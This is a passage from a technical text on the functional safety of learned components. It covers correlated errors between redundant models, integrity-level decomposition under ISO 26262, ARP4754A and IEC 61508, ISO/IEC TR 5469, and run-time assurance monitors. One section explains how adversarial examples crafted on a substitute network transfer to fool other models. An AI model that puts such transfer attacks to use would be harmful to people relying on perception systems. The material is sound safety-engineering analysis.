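An AI adviser can gradually become the operator's only source of information. An operator who has seen the AI make 500 correct suggestions may stop looking at the camera image and approve whatever it suggests. A reviewer who checks only the wiring diagram will still count the operator as an independent safeguard, because the wiring has not changed. Nagy and Miller include excessive trust in their list of ways that people and AI can fail together. The reviewer could test whether the operator still counts by giving operators some wrong suggestions during exercises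 and recording how many they reject.

### Assuming that the AI fails

The worked example assumes that the AI fails and then counts the remaining safeguards. The guidance in MIL-STD-882E already does this for known software defects. Assuming failure extends the method to defects that nobody has found yet.

Engineers applying the rule have to assume the worst output the AI could produce, not just that it stops working. If the robot's network shuts down, the compartment stays locked and nobody gets hurt, but if the network identifies a stranger as the recipient with high confidence, the other safeguards have to prevent the delivery.

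A major advantage of the rule is that nobody has to estimate the AI's error rate. The result also stays valid when developers retrain the network, as long as they don't change the other safeguards or make them depend on the network. Because reviewers must ask what each safeguard would do if the AI were wrong, they are likely to notice when two locks and an operator all rely on the same signal.

The main objection to the rule is that it ignores how reliable a network is. A network that errs once in 10,000 missions gets no more credit than one that errs once in ten, although the locks would have to stop a thousand times as many wrong deliveries with the worse one. The rule therefore gives developers no reason to choose the better network. It also holds AI to a stricter standard than people, since an operator can get credit for being right 999 times in 1,000 while an AI with a better record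 gets none.

Relying on the AI for a small part of the required safety may not take much testing. On paper, the system in the worked example would need one lock instead of two if the AI erred no more than once in 100 missions, and 300 error-free missions would support that claim with 95% confidence. Showing that the AI met the target without a lock would take 3 million error-free missions.

This argument is reasonable only if the tests include the conditions of real missions in the right proportions and the network stays the same afterwards. The AI's errors must also be independent of the lock's failures. Heavy rain, for example, might blur the camera and damage the tag reader at the same time. Even then, an AI that errs once in 100 missions would still pass the 300-mission test about one time in 20. For a hazard that could kill, a second independent lock seems a better choice if it is practical.

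The rule is least helpful when no conventional safeguard can detect the hazard. Nagy and Miller give the example of a weapon that must distinguish a missile launcher from a church steeple or a hospital tower. They note that machine learning often identifies objects correctly about 90% of the time, which is not good enough when a mistake could destroy a hospital. A simple switch or pressure sensor can't tell these targets apart. If engineers assume that the AI fails, they have no safeguards left to count, and the rule gives the same result for a network that is wrong 1,000 times in 10,000 as for one that is wrong once.

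Engineers can sometimes use a simpler condition that conventional equipment can check. They could prevent a weapon from arming outside an area that planners had searched for hospitals and churches, though this would not protect a hospital the planners had missed. For a delivery robot that might run into people, a bumper switch can detect contact and stop the motors. This prevents injury only if the robot moves slowly enough, so the engineers would also have to limit its speed.

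A person with an independent view of the target could also provide protection, if they have time to look and decide. If they don't, and no simpler condition would work, the engineers must either abandon that use of the AI or claim credit for its ability to recognize the hazard. The Military Aviation Authority allows for such a claim, and requires clear performance targets for AI components in their operating context and evidence proportionate to the risk if those components fail.

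## Whether a second learned model adds protection

When no switch or simple sensor can detect a hazard, engineers may add a second learned component to catch the first one's mistakes. Researchers call this N-version machine learning, after N-version programming. An ensemble is a group of models whose outputs a system combines.

How much the second model helps depends on how the system uses it. If a car brakes when either of two detectors reports a pedestrian, it fails to brake only when both miss the same pedestrian, but it also brakes for false alarms from either one. A system can instead compare the two models' answers and stop if they differ. This catches errors even when both models are wrong, unless they give the same wrong answer, such as the same incorrect speed limit for a road sign.

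### Ways to make the second model different

Two copies of one trained network make the same errors on the same input, so engineers have to vary something.

| What differs | Shared causes it can remove | Shared causes it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of training examples | Errors that depend on chance during training | Everything else in this table |
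| Architecture, the network's internal structure | Weaknesses of one structure, such as poor handling of small objects | Gaps and wrong labels in the training data, and a blocked sensor |
| Training data | Gaps and wrong labels in one dataset | Conditions that neither dataset covers |
| Sensor | Glare or dirt that affects only one sensor | Hidden or distant objects, and shared power or clocks |
| Task | Errors in recognizing one kind of object | A blocked sensor, if both tasks use it |

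Engineers might train two networks on different tasks, one to detect pedestrians and the other to determine whether the road ahead is clear of any obstacle. An unusual costume could cause the first to miss a pedestrian without affecting the second, but fog could cause both to fail if they share a camera.

*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes two networks that read airport signs. The networks have different architectures, programming languages and developers, and their training images were generated with different flight simulators. A monitor blocks the output if the networks disagree. However, both networks take their images from one camera, and the requirements for both datasets list the same three airports and four types of weather, so an unfamiliar sign at a fourth airport could mislead both. The team measured how closely the networks' outputs matched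 but did not report how often both were wrong.

### Two detectors that share 30% of their misses

Suppose each of two detectors misses one object in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss one object in a million. But suppose the second detector misses 30% of the objects that the first one misses:

0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000

Each detector finds 99.9% of objects, but both miss the same object 300 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Adding the second detector therefore makes a missed object about 3.3 times less likely, rather than the 1,000 times expected with independent errors.

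Simple agreement barely reveals this problem. Two independent detectors of this quality would be both right or both wrong on 99.80% of objects, and these two are on 99.86%. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) removes the agreement expected by chance, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. In this example it is about 0.3. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that kappa cannot be high when two models differ greatly in accuracy. A low value can therefore be misleading. If a weak model errs on 10% of inputs, including all of the 1% on which a better model errs, kappa is only about 0.17, but the weak model catches none of the better model's errors.

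*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) uses another measure, the reliability gain from voting as a share of the gain expected if failures were independent. A similar calculation for the two detectors gives 70%, which makes a 3.3-fold reduction in missed objects sound impressive. The share of the first model's errors that the second also makes, used at the start of this example, is a better measure for a safety argument.

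### Measured overlap between image networks

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of small networks to recognize handwritten letters and small photographs. They measured the correlation between the two networks' errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. When failures are rare, this correlation affects joint failures in almost the same way as the beta factor.

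When both networks learned from the same data, the correlation was about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs. Using different architectures or methods of setting the starting weights hardly changed it. Training the networks on separate data reduced it to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs.

The lower correlation did not reduce joint failures, because the networks trained on separate data were less accurate. Their average accuracy was about 90% instead of 91% on letters, and 66% instead of 72% on photographs. These figures imply that both networks failed on about 6.5% of letters whether or not they were trained on separate data, and that the joint failure rate on photographs rose from about 22% to 26% with separate data.

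Gottschalk and colleagues also trained pairs of networks with a penalty for making the same errors. A strong penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3 but reduced average accuracy on letters from 91% to 72%. A milder penalty reduced the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy from 93.5% to almost 94.5%.

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) uses measures Machida developed to test how well object detectors cover one another's errors. The test images came from a driving simulator, and both missed objects and false detections counted as errors. A single detector got 19.4% of objects wrong. Adding a second, different detector reduced the share that every detector got wrong to 9.6%, and using five reduced it to 4.4%. When one detector was given images from five cameras spaced up to 1.2 meters apart, the share of objects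 it got wrong in all five views was 9.7%.

Nagao and Machida also tested every pair from a group of seven detectors. Their results imply that two similar detectors from the YOLO family shared about three-quarters of their errors, while two with different designs, FCOS and SSD, shared about 36% of them. Independent detectors with these error rates would have shared about a fifth of them.

A system benefits from the extra coverage of multiple detectors only if it can tell which one is right when they disagree. A system that kept objects reported by at least half of its four detectors scored 0.609 on a standard measure of detection quality that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.588 for the best single detector. Adding a fifth detector lowered the score to 0.559.

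### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Two accurate language models agree on most questions because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counts how often they chose the same wrong answer.

| Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
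|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but agreement also rose with accuracy after the researchers allowed for those links. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Replacing both models with better ones could therefore reduce errors but increase the share that comparing their answers fails to detect.

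The random baseline assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely, so some of the excess agreement may come from one especially plausible wrong option rather than from anything the models share. In either case, a system that compares the models' answers misses the error when both give the same wrong answer. These percentages do not show how often both models are wrong, so they cannot be used to calculate a joint failure rate.

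Adding models helps less than their number suggests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong, so no method of choosing among their answers could have got those right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

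A formula in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) converts N votes, whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, into an equivalent number of independent votes:

N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

When errors have a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are worth about 2.6 independent ones, and a thousand are worth only about 3.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors when they estimated quantities (independent errors would have a correlation of zero). At that correlation, thirty estimates were worth only about 1.65 independent ones. These figures describe how much averaging or voting reduces random variation, not the chance that every model is wrong.

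### Why agreement means little on rare inputs

If neither model saw a certain kind of situation in training, each has to extend patterns from more common ones, and both may extend them in the same wrong way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one input in 10,000 shows an overturned truck and that each model mistakes 90% of these trucks for open road. On all other inputs, each model errs once in 1,000. Assume also that the models err independently within each group. The probabilities that both are wrong are:

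Ordinary inputs: 0.9999 × 0.001² ≈ 1 in a million

Overturned trucks: 0.0001 × 0.9² = 81 in a million

Almost 99% of joint errors therefore involve overturned trucks. If the models can answer only "open road" or "blocked", they are right more than 99.99% of the time overall when they agree. But when there is an overturned truck, both are wrong 81% of the time and both are right only 1% of the time, so when they agree, they are wrong 81 times out of 82. This is an extreme case of the varying difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described.

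A second network may add little protection even when both networks are confident. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the letters by how uncertain the two networks were. Even with different training data and architectures, the networks' errors had a correlation of at least 0.98 on the half of the letters they were most certain about, compared with 0.27 on the least certain eighth. The networks probably made few errors on the letters they were sure about, so the higher figure is less precise, but it suggests that when one network made a confident error, the other was usually wrong too.

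### Attacks that work on both models

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to cause a network to make a mistake. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2014 that examples made for one network can also fool others with different architectures and training data, according to *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025). An attacker can therefore build a substitute network, find an input that fools it, and use that input against a system whose workings are secret. An altered road sign that fools two detectors is a common cause of failure for both.

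In some systems, attacks that fool one model rarely fool another. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) tested networks that predict heat and fluid flow in nuclear systems. Changes to a single input fooled one network design 83% of the time, but the same changes fooled the other designs only 2% to 6% of the time. Attacks made against two of the other designs transferred 9% to 36% of the time. The paper argues that combining different designs would provide natural protection. That is reasonable against an attacker who targets only one design, but an attacker who knows about both designs in a combined system could look for an input that fools both.

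Training a network to resist attacks can give it weaknesses that other networks share. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that attacks could transfer more strongly between networks trained this way, even when their architectures differed. It also warns that tests with large alterations can exaggerate transfer, because a badly distorted image may confuse many networks that share no particular weakness.

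### When different sensors help

The best evidence for a second learned channel comes from giving it different inputs from the first. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran one detector on camera images and another on LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, and recorded which detector found each of 187,544 objects around a car. The table shows how often both detectors would miss an object if their errors were independent, calculated from these results.

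| Distance | LiDAR misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | Share of LiDAR misses that the camera finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 67% |
| 10–30 m | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 36% |
| 30–50 m | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 18% |
| Over 50 m | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 6% |
| All | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 22% |

Within 10 meters, the camera detector found two-thirds of the objects that the LiDAR detector missed, so using both cut the chance of missing an object by a factor of three. Beyond 50 meters, the camera added almost nothing. The reduction at close range could matter a great deal to a pedestrian, but it is small compared with the factor of 10,000 assumed for the delivery robot's lock.

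Cao and colleagues counted an object as missed if the detector's box did not overlap its true position closely enough in a single frame. A moving car normally has many chances to detect the same object, so these percentages are not collision rates. The researchers also did not separate the results by weather or lighting, so the table cannot show how much the camera would help at night or in heavy rain.

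Other results also favor giving models different inputs. *VaLID* (2024) found that camera models, including a general-purpose one, identified objects that a LiDAR detector had missed. Gottschalk and colleagues gave five networks views of the same three-dimensional digit from different angles. A single network failed on about 25% of digits, but all five failed together on only 3%. When five networks instead saw the same image of a letter, a single network failed on 9% of letters and all five failed together on 4%. The different views gave a much larger improvement, but the networks' errors still had an average correlation of about 0.25. If the errors had been independent, all five networks would have failed together on only about 0.1% of digits.

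Different sensors can still depend on the same equipment. Sunlight may blind a camera without affecting radar, but *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that software faults can freeze or delay sensor data before the system combines it. If the same faulty clock marks old camera and LiDAR readings as current, both detectors may work correctly and still report an empty road after a pedestrian has entered it.

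### What to measure before claiming credit

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) recommends using diverse models without assuming that they fail independently. Where possible, engineers should measure how much the models' errors overlap. This requires recording both models' results on the same inputs and reporting joint errors separately for conditions such as darkness, rain and unusual objects, because a single average could hide a condition in which the second model never helps. Engineers need to repeat the measurements after retraining either model.

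The amount of data engineers need depends on how much protection they want to claim from the second model. Suppose two detectors each miss one object in 1,000. If the second detector finds all 30 objects in a sample of the first detector's misses, engineers can say with 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 10% of the objects the first one misses. Collecting those 30 misses takes about 30,000 objects. To show that the second detector misses no more than one in 1,000 of the objects the first one misses, as independence would require, engineers would need about 3,000 misses, and therefore 3 million objects. They would need as many to test directly whether the pair misses no more than one object in a million. Gottschalk and colleagues likewise concluded that, for self-driving cars, proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system.

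Engineers have to count separate encounters rather than frames, because missing the same pedestrian in 30 frames does not count as 30 separate tests. This takes much more driving. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes that even different driving sequences may not be independent if they come from the same recording session.

The credit should also allow for uncertainty in the measurement. If the second detector misses 9 of the first one's 30 misses, the measured overlap is 30%, which suggests a 3.3-fold reduction in risk. But with only 30 cases, the true overlap could be as high as about 47% at the same level of confidence, so the engineers could claim only about a twofold reduction.

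## Trading independence against development rigor

Measuring how often two safeguards fail together takes more data than most developers can collect. Standards for cars, aircraft and industrial equipment rely instead on how carefully engineers built each safeguard. They grade that care with an integrity level and let two independent lower-level safeguards meet a requirement that would otherwise need one higher-level safeguard. MIL-STD-882E makes a similar trade when it drops code analysis from the minimum tasks for software in control category 3 whose failure could be catastrophic.

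### What an integrity level demands

Analog Devices' *When Two Isn't Better Than One* lists three requirements for a safety function to claim a safety integrity level (SIL) under IEC 61508: a low enough rate of dangerous failures, enough hardware fault tolerance for its safe failure fraction, and freedom from design errors. Nobody can demonstrate freedom from design errors directly, so the standard instead rates the measures that developers took against systematic failures. This rating, called systematic capability (SC), runs from 1 to 4, like the SIL. A controller with very reliable chips and a carelessly written program could have a hardware failure rate good enough for SIL 3 but a systematic capability of only 1.

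Carmakers use ISO 26262, which defines Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often people are in situations where it could cause harm, and how easily a driver could avoid that harm. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes the resulting level as the degree of rigor required. For handling software errors, for example, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation at ASIL C and adds independent parallel redundancy at ASIL D. Functions below ASIL A are labeled QM (quality management) and need only a company's normal quality process, according to *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018).

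Aircraft makers use development assurance levels (DALs). A function whose failure would be catastrophic starts at level A, a hazardous one at B, a major one at C and a minor one at D. Level E is for functions with no effect on safety. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, sets 71 objectives for level A and 69 for level B. Among other differences, level A testing must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

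### Three rules for splitting a requirement

The argument for accepting lower levels is that a systematic fault in one of two independent elements does no harm unless the other also fails (an AND-gate), so each element can carry a somewhat greater risk of mistakes. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) gives practical reasons for using this option: a complex element may be unable to meet a high level, meeting it may cost too much, or the developers may not have followed ISO 26262. All of these can apply to a neural network.

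ISO 26262 calls the split ASIL decomposition and allows these pairs:

| Original requirement | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | D + QM, C + A, or B + B |
| ASIL C | C + QM, or B + A |
| ASIL B | B + QM, or A + A |
| ASIL A | A + QM |

If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the two levels in each pair add up to the original level. Engineers keep the original level in brackets, so they write each half of a B + B split as "ASIL B(D)". They must still combine and test the two halves to ASIL D. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) states that each element must be able to satisfy the original requirement alone and that the elements must be sufficiently independent. If they are not independent, both keep the original level, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019).

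For aircraft, the rules are in ARP4754, a set of recommended practices from the engineering society SAE. They depend on the functional failure set, which slides from the FAA Software & AEH Conference's *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008) define as one or more members whose random failures or development errors lead to a particular failure condition. If the set has only one member, that member takes the full level. If it has several independent members, the 2010 edition, ARP4754A, offers two options:

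| Severity | Single member | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One member at A, the others at C or higher | Two members at B, the others at C or higher |
| Hazardous | B | One member at B, the others at D or higher | Two members at C, the others at D or higher |

A member needs a higher level than the table shows if an error in it alone could cause serious enough harm. ARP4754A also distinguishes two kinds of independence. Functional independence means the members have different functions and therefore different requirements, so they are less likely to share a requirements mistake. Item development independence means different people or methods produced the hardware or software. *DALculus*, by Bieber, Delmas and Seguin, turns the allocation rules into a formal theory so that a computer can check them.

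Under IEC 61508, two sufficiently independent elements with a systematic capability (SC) of N can together count as N + 1, if the safety function fails only when both have a systematic fault. Two SC 2 elements can therefore meet the systematic requirement for SIL 3. Kenexis' *systematic safety integrity what you need to know* adds that engineers must justify the independence with a common-cause failure analysis. Microchip's *Rationale* points out that engineers can use an element this way only once, so four SC 1 elements cannot become two SC 2 pairs and then one SC 3 system. ISO 26262, by contrast, lets engineers split a requirement repeatedly, for example from one at ASIL D into two at ASIL B and then four at ASIL A.

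### One braking function under all three rules

The table's example is a driverless truck that moves containers around a port and must stop before it hits a person. It has two safety channels: a camera with a neural network that recognizes people, and a laser scanner with a conventional program that stops the truck for any object in its path. The channels have separate computers and power supplies, and either can apply the brakes. Aircraft rules would not apply to a truck, but the table applies them to the same function to make comparison easier.

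| Scheme | Requirement | Scanner carries the full burden | Channels share it equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | ASIL D | Scanner D, network QM | Both B |
| ARP4754A | Catastrophic | Scanner A, network at least C | Both B |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 3 | Scanner SC 3, network unrated | Both SC 2 |

The schemes differ most when the network can reach only a low level. Under ISO 26262, engineers can reduce the scanner from ASIL D to ASIL C if the network meets ASIL A. Under IEC 61508, the scanner would still need SC 3 if the network reached only SC 1. In the aircraft scheme, the network must reach level C even if the scanner is at level A, if the safety argument counts the network as a member of the failure set.

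The scanner must also be able, on its own, to detect people early enough for the truck to stop. Suppose it detects people reliably up to 10 meters away, the brakes respond after half a second, and the truck then slows by 4 meters per second every second. The truck needs about 6.6 meters to stop from 20 km/h, but about 21 meters from 40 km/h. At the higher speed, only the camera can detect people far enough away, so the engineers cannot split the requirement, and the network would have to meet ASIL D by itself.

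A split also covers only the requirement that engineers divided. If the network brakes hard for a shadow, a truck behind might hit the vehicle, and the scanner can't prevent the braking because either channel can apply the brakes on its own. A network rated QM for failing to detect people may therefore need a higher level for false braking.

### What the split assumes

All three schemes require independence, but none limits how often systematic faults may make both elements fail together. Engineers look for shared causes instead. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separate teams can make overlapping mistakes that such a search would miss. Any error in the original requirement also affects both elements.

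IEC 61508 attaches no probabilities to systematic capability, but its limits for hardware failures give a rough idea of how much two systems' failures can overlap under its rule. A safety system that acts less than once a year must fail in fewer than 1 in 100 demands for SIL 2 and fewer than 1 in 1,000 for SIL 3. If two independent systems each failed in almost 1 in 100 demands, both would fail together in about 1 in 10,000, far fewer than SIL 3 allows. The pair would still meet SIL 3 if the second system failed in a tenth of the demands that the first missed, but not if it failed in 30% of them, as in the earlier example of two detectors. The car rule leaves less margin in one respect, because two ASIL B elements can meet ASIL D, which is two levels higher.

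The schemes also assume that more rigorous development leaves fewer systematic faults. This is plausible for conventional software, where careful reading of the code can reveal mistakes like the Therac-25's counter fault, but much less plausible for a neural network's errors in recognizing people. The extra code tests required for level A do not check what the network has learned.

A network that doesn't meet its assigned ASIL can therefore make the truck more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scanner built to ASIL D misses one person in 100,000, and one built to ASIL B misses one in 1,000. If the engineers choose the B + B split, the network must catch 99% of the people the scanner misses to match the original scanner. If it catches only 90%, the truck misses one person in 10,000, ten times as many as with the ASIL D scanner alone.

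### What level a learned component can hold

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) assessed the software requirements of ISO 26262 and found that the standard's mechanisms for detecting and handling errors can generally work as well for learned components as for written programs. For example, a program can check that a network's output is within a permitted range regardless of how the network produced it. But *Safely Entering the Deep* concludes that some of the standard's process requirements cannot apply to software units based on machine learning.

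In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, reaches a similar conclusion about conventional safety standards in general. It says that developers build AI with methods very different from those the standards recommend, and that alternative safety arguments must fill the gap. It also says that AI has no generally agreed norms for good safety practice.

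Engineers who use only the conventional tasks could justify a high integrity level for the code that runs a network, but not for the network's ability to recognize people. They should therefore treat the truck's camera channel as QM under ISO 26262 and as having no systematic capability under IEC 61508.

### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, an international technical report on AI in safety functions, notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. Its example classification scheme begins with how engineers use the AI. India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

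| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the port |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions | Network applies the brakes |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions | Network reports a dirty camera lens |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | AI tool helps write the scanner's braking program |
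| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot make automated decisions | AI tool helps write a fault-reporting program |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Route planner changes how often trucks meet people |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Fuel forecast runs on an isolated computer |

The scheme also sorts technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For Class III, no known methods were sufficient when ISO and IEC published the report. One component can contain technology from more than one class. The C++ libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

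At usage level D, engineers can apply existing risk-reduction methods whatever the class. At every other level, Class III has no accepted route, and the AI must finish learning before anyone uses it. For Class II, under TR 5469, engineers choose the properties the AI needs, then the methods and acceptance criteria to achieve them, in three stages: collecting data, building a model from it, and producing outputs.

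Neither scale is an integrity level. A Class II network has a possible route to acceptance, but an engineer cannot tell from the class whether it can hold SC 1 or SC 2. Engineers who take away the network's safety credit still have to decide how to treat it. If the scanner provides all the required risk reduction, they might move the camera channel from A1 to C, which includes AI that provides extra risk reduction and whose failure is not critical. They could not move it to D, because it can still apply the brakes. A Class III network has no accepted route at C either.

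### Ladkin's criticism

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, objects to the architecture that TR 5469 uses to describe AI. The report describes AI as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that uses the model to produce an output such as a prediction. It says the algorithm must be correct but plays no safety role, and that existing standards can often handle it. Ladkin compares this with adaptive control, in which a neural network adjusts the commands to a vehicle's actuators. After an airliner lost its normal flight controls in an accident, NASA used such a network to fly another airliner, an MD-11, by varying engine thrust.

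Ladkin argues that the controller is the part of an adaptive control system that corresponds to the algorithm. It contains a neural network, embodies the application's goals, and can cause harm directly by sending a wrong command. A safety function would have to be placed between the controller and the actuators. He also points out that TR 5469's list of terms does not define "model" or "algorithm", and that other international standards define "algorithm" in more than one way.

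His objection about undefined terms is sound, but his architectural objection depends on where engineers draw the line between model and algorithm. If they called the controller's trained weights the model and the code that multiplies them the algorithm, the description in TR 5469 would fit a control network reasonably well. But the MD-11's network kept adapting in flight, which the report's classification doesn't permit for AI in a safety function. The truck's camera network fits more easily, because it detects whether a person is present and ordinary code then applies the brakes.

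Ladkin proposes judging a model by whether its subject has definite answers, whether the model's answers are accurate, and whether it can show the reasoning behind them. TR 5469 is guidance and contains no mandatory requirements, but Ladkin warns that courts may treat even guidance as a sign of how the profession thinks engineers should work.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC TS 22440

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, its specification for AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that carmakers use it with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a function performs inadequately even though nothing has broken. ISO/PAS 8800 allocates safety requirements to the AI system and adapts the development cycle to machine learning. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes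 how engineers derive these requirements from sources such as the range of inputs the AI will receive, safety analyses, and weaknesses that appear in operation. For the port truck, engineers might require the network to detect people lying down, then check that the training data include enough examples.

The specification does not define how good the network must be. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the specification assumes somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI. The paper argues that existing standards provide no way to do this for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions.

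ISO and IEC are also preparing TS 22440, a technical specification to follow TR 5469, with requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI as a development tool. Engineers will use it alongside existing safety standards. The comment period on the draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed in April 2026, and none of the three parts appears to have been published yet. The decomposition rules may change too. In July 2024, ISO marked the part of ISO 26262 that contains them (ISO, 2018) for revision. It has a working draft of the next edition, but the 2018 rules remain in force.

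### Whether the learned part should earn a level

Many engineers would assign no integrity level to the learned component and rely entirely on a conventional component for safety. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) takes this approach with a monitor that detects when an AI component has failed without warning and puts the system into a safe state. Assessors can then use existing standards without having to give credit for development tasks that may not reduce the network's errors. If the monitor is independent of the network, engineers can retrain the network without reopening the safety argument, as they can when they assume that the AI fails.

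A high ASIL does not help if the conventional part cannot detect the danger. Even a monitor built to ASIL D will miss 10% of a network's dangerous errors if it can detect only 90% of them. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* also points out that the designers of ISO 26262 mainly had in mind functions that can safely switch off, while an automated vehicle has to be fail-operational. The port truck is an exception, because it can stop where it is.

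The alternative is to define development tasks specific to machine learning and assign a component a level when its developers complete them. ISO/PAS 8800 and the Class II route in TR 5469 take a similar approach, although neither converts the tasks into an ASIL or SIL. Engineers would check that the training data cover the expected conditions, measure errors separately in each condition, and fix the weights before use. This approach rewards developers for building a better network, and it may be the only option when no conventional device can recognize the hazard. However, it is hard to know how much confidence the level justifies, because the tasks are too new to have a record comparable to the decades of service experience behind conventional software tasks. A decomposition table would nevertheless treat an ASIL B network as equal to an ASIL B program.

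Testing could support a low safety integrity level (SIL). For safety functions that act more than once a year, IEC 61508 requires fewer than one dangerous hardware failure per 100,000 hours on average at SIL 1, and each higher level is ten times stricter. If engineers applied the same limits to a network's errors, 300,000 hours without a dangerous error would support SIL 1 with 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 trucks, each working 3,000 hours a year, would take one year to log those hours. The fleet would need ten years for SIL 2 and 100 years for SIL 3, and the network and the port's conditions would have to stay the same throughout.

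It is therefore safer to assign the network no level where a conventional channel can do the job, because the safety argument then doesn't depend on any help the network provides. At the port, this would mean limiting the trucks to a speed at which the scanner can stop them in time. At 40 km/h, the network would have to meet the whole requirement alone, and no fleet could test it for long enough to show that it does.

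## Run-time monitors and backup controllers

The port truck's laser scanner can apply the brakes whatever the neural network does. Engineers call this run-time assurance. A run-time monitor watches a function in operation and hands control to a backup, or puts the system into a safe state, before the system crosses a safety limit. This lets engineers use a network they can't verify, but only if the monitor detects trouble while the backup still has time to act.

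### Simplex and ASTM F3269

Most of these designs descend from the Simplex architecture, which was about 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) described it. Simplex gives a machine two controllers and a decision module that chooses between them. The advanced controller performs better but is uncertified. Engineers certify the simpler baseline controller and the decision module in advance.

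ASTM F3269, a standard practice for unmanned aircraft, applies the same idea to flight. It covers aircraft with "complex functions", which can include neural networks. In a drone that must stay inside a permitted area, the parts would work in this order:

1. The complex function reads the sensors and proposes a command, such as a turn.
2. The monitor uses conventional navigation instruments to calculate whether the drone could still turn back in time after obeying that command.
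3. If it could, the switch passes the command to the controls unchanged.
4. If it couldn't, the switch gives control to the backup, a simple autopilot that turns the drone around or lands it.

Cofer (2020) reports in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that the standard's developers hoped the FAA would let makers change the complex function after initial certification without recertifying the aircraft. An independent monitor offers the same advantage when engineers retrain a network. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that a proven monitor and backup protect the system whatever controls it, even a human pilot, though they still want some confidence in that controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also treats run-time protection as an addition to testing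 and verification before use, not a replacement.

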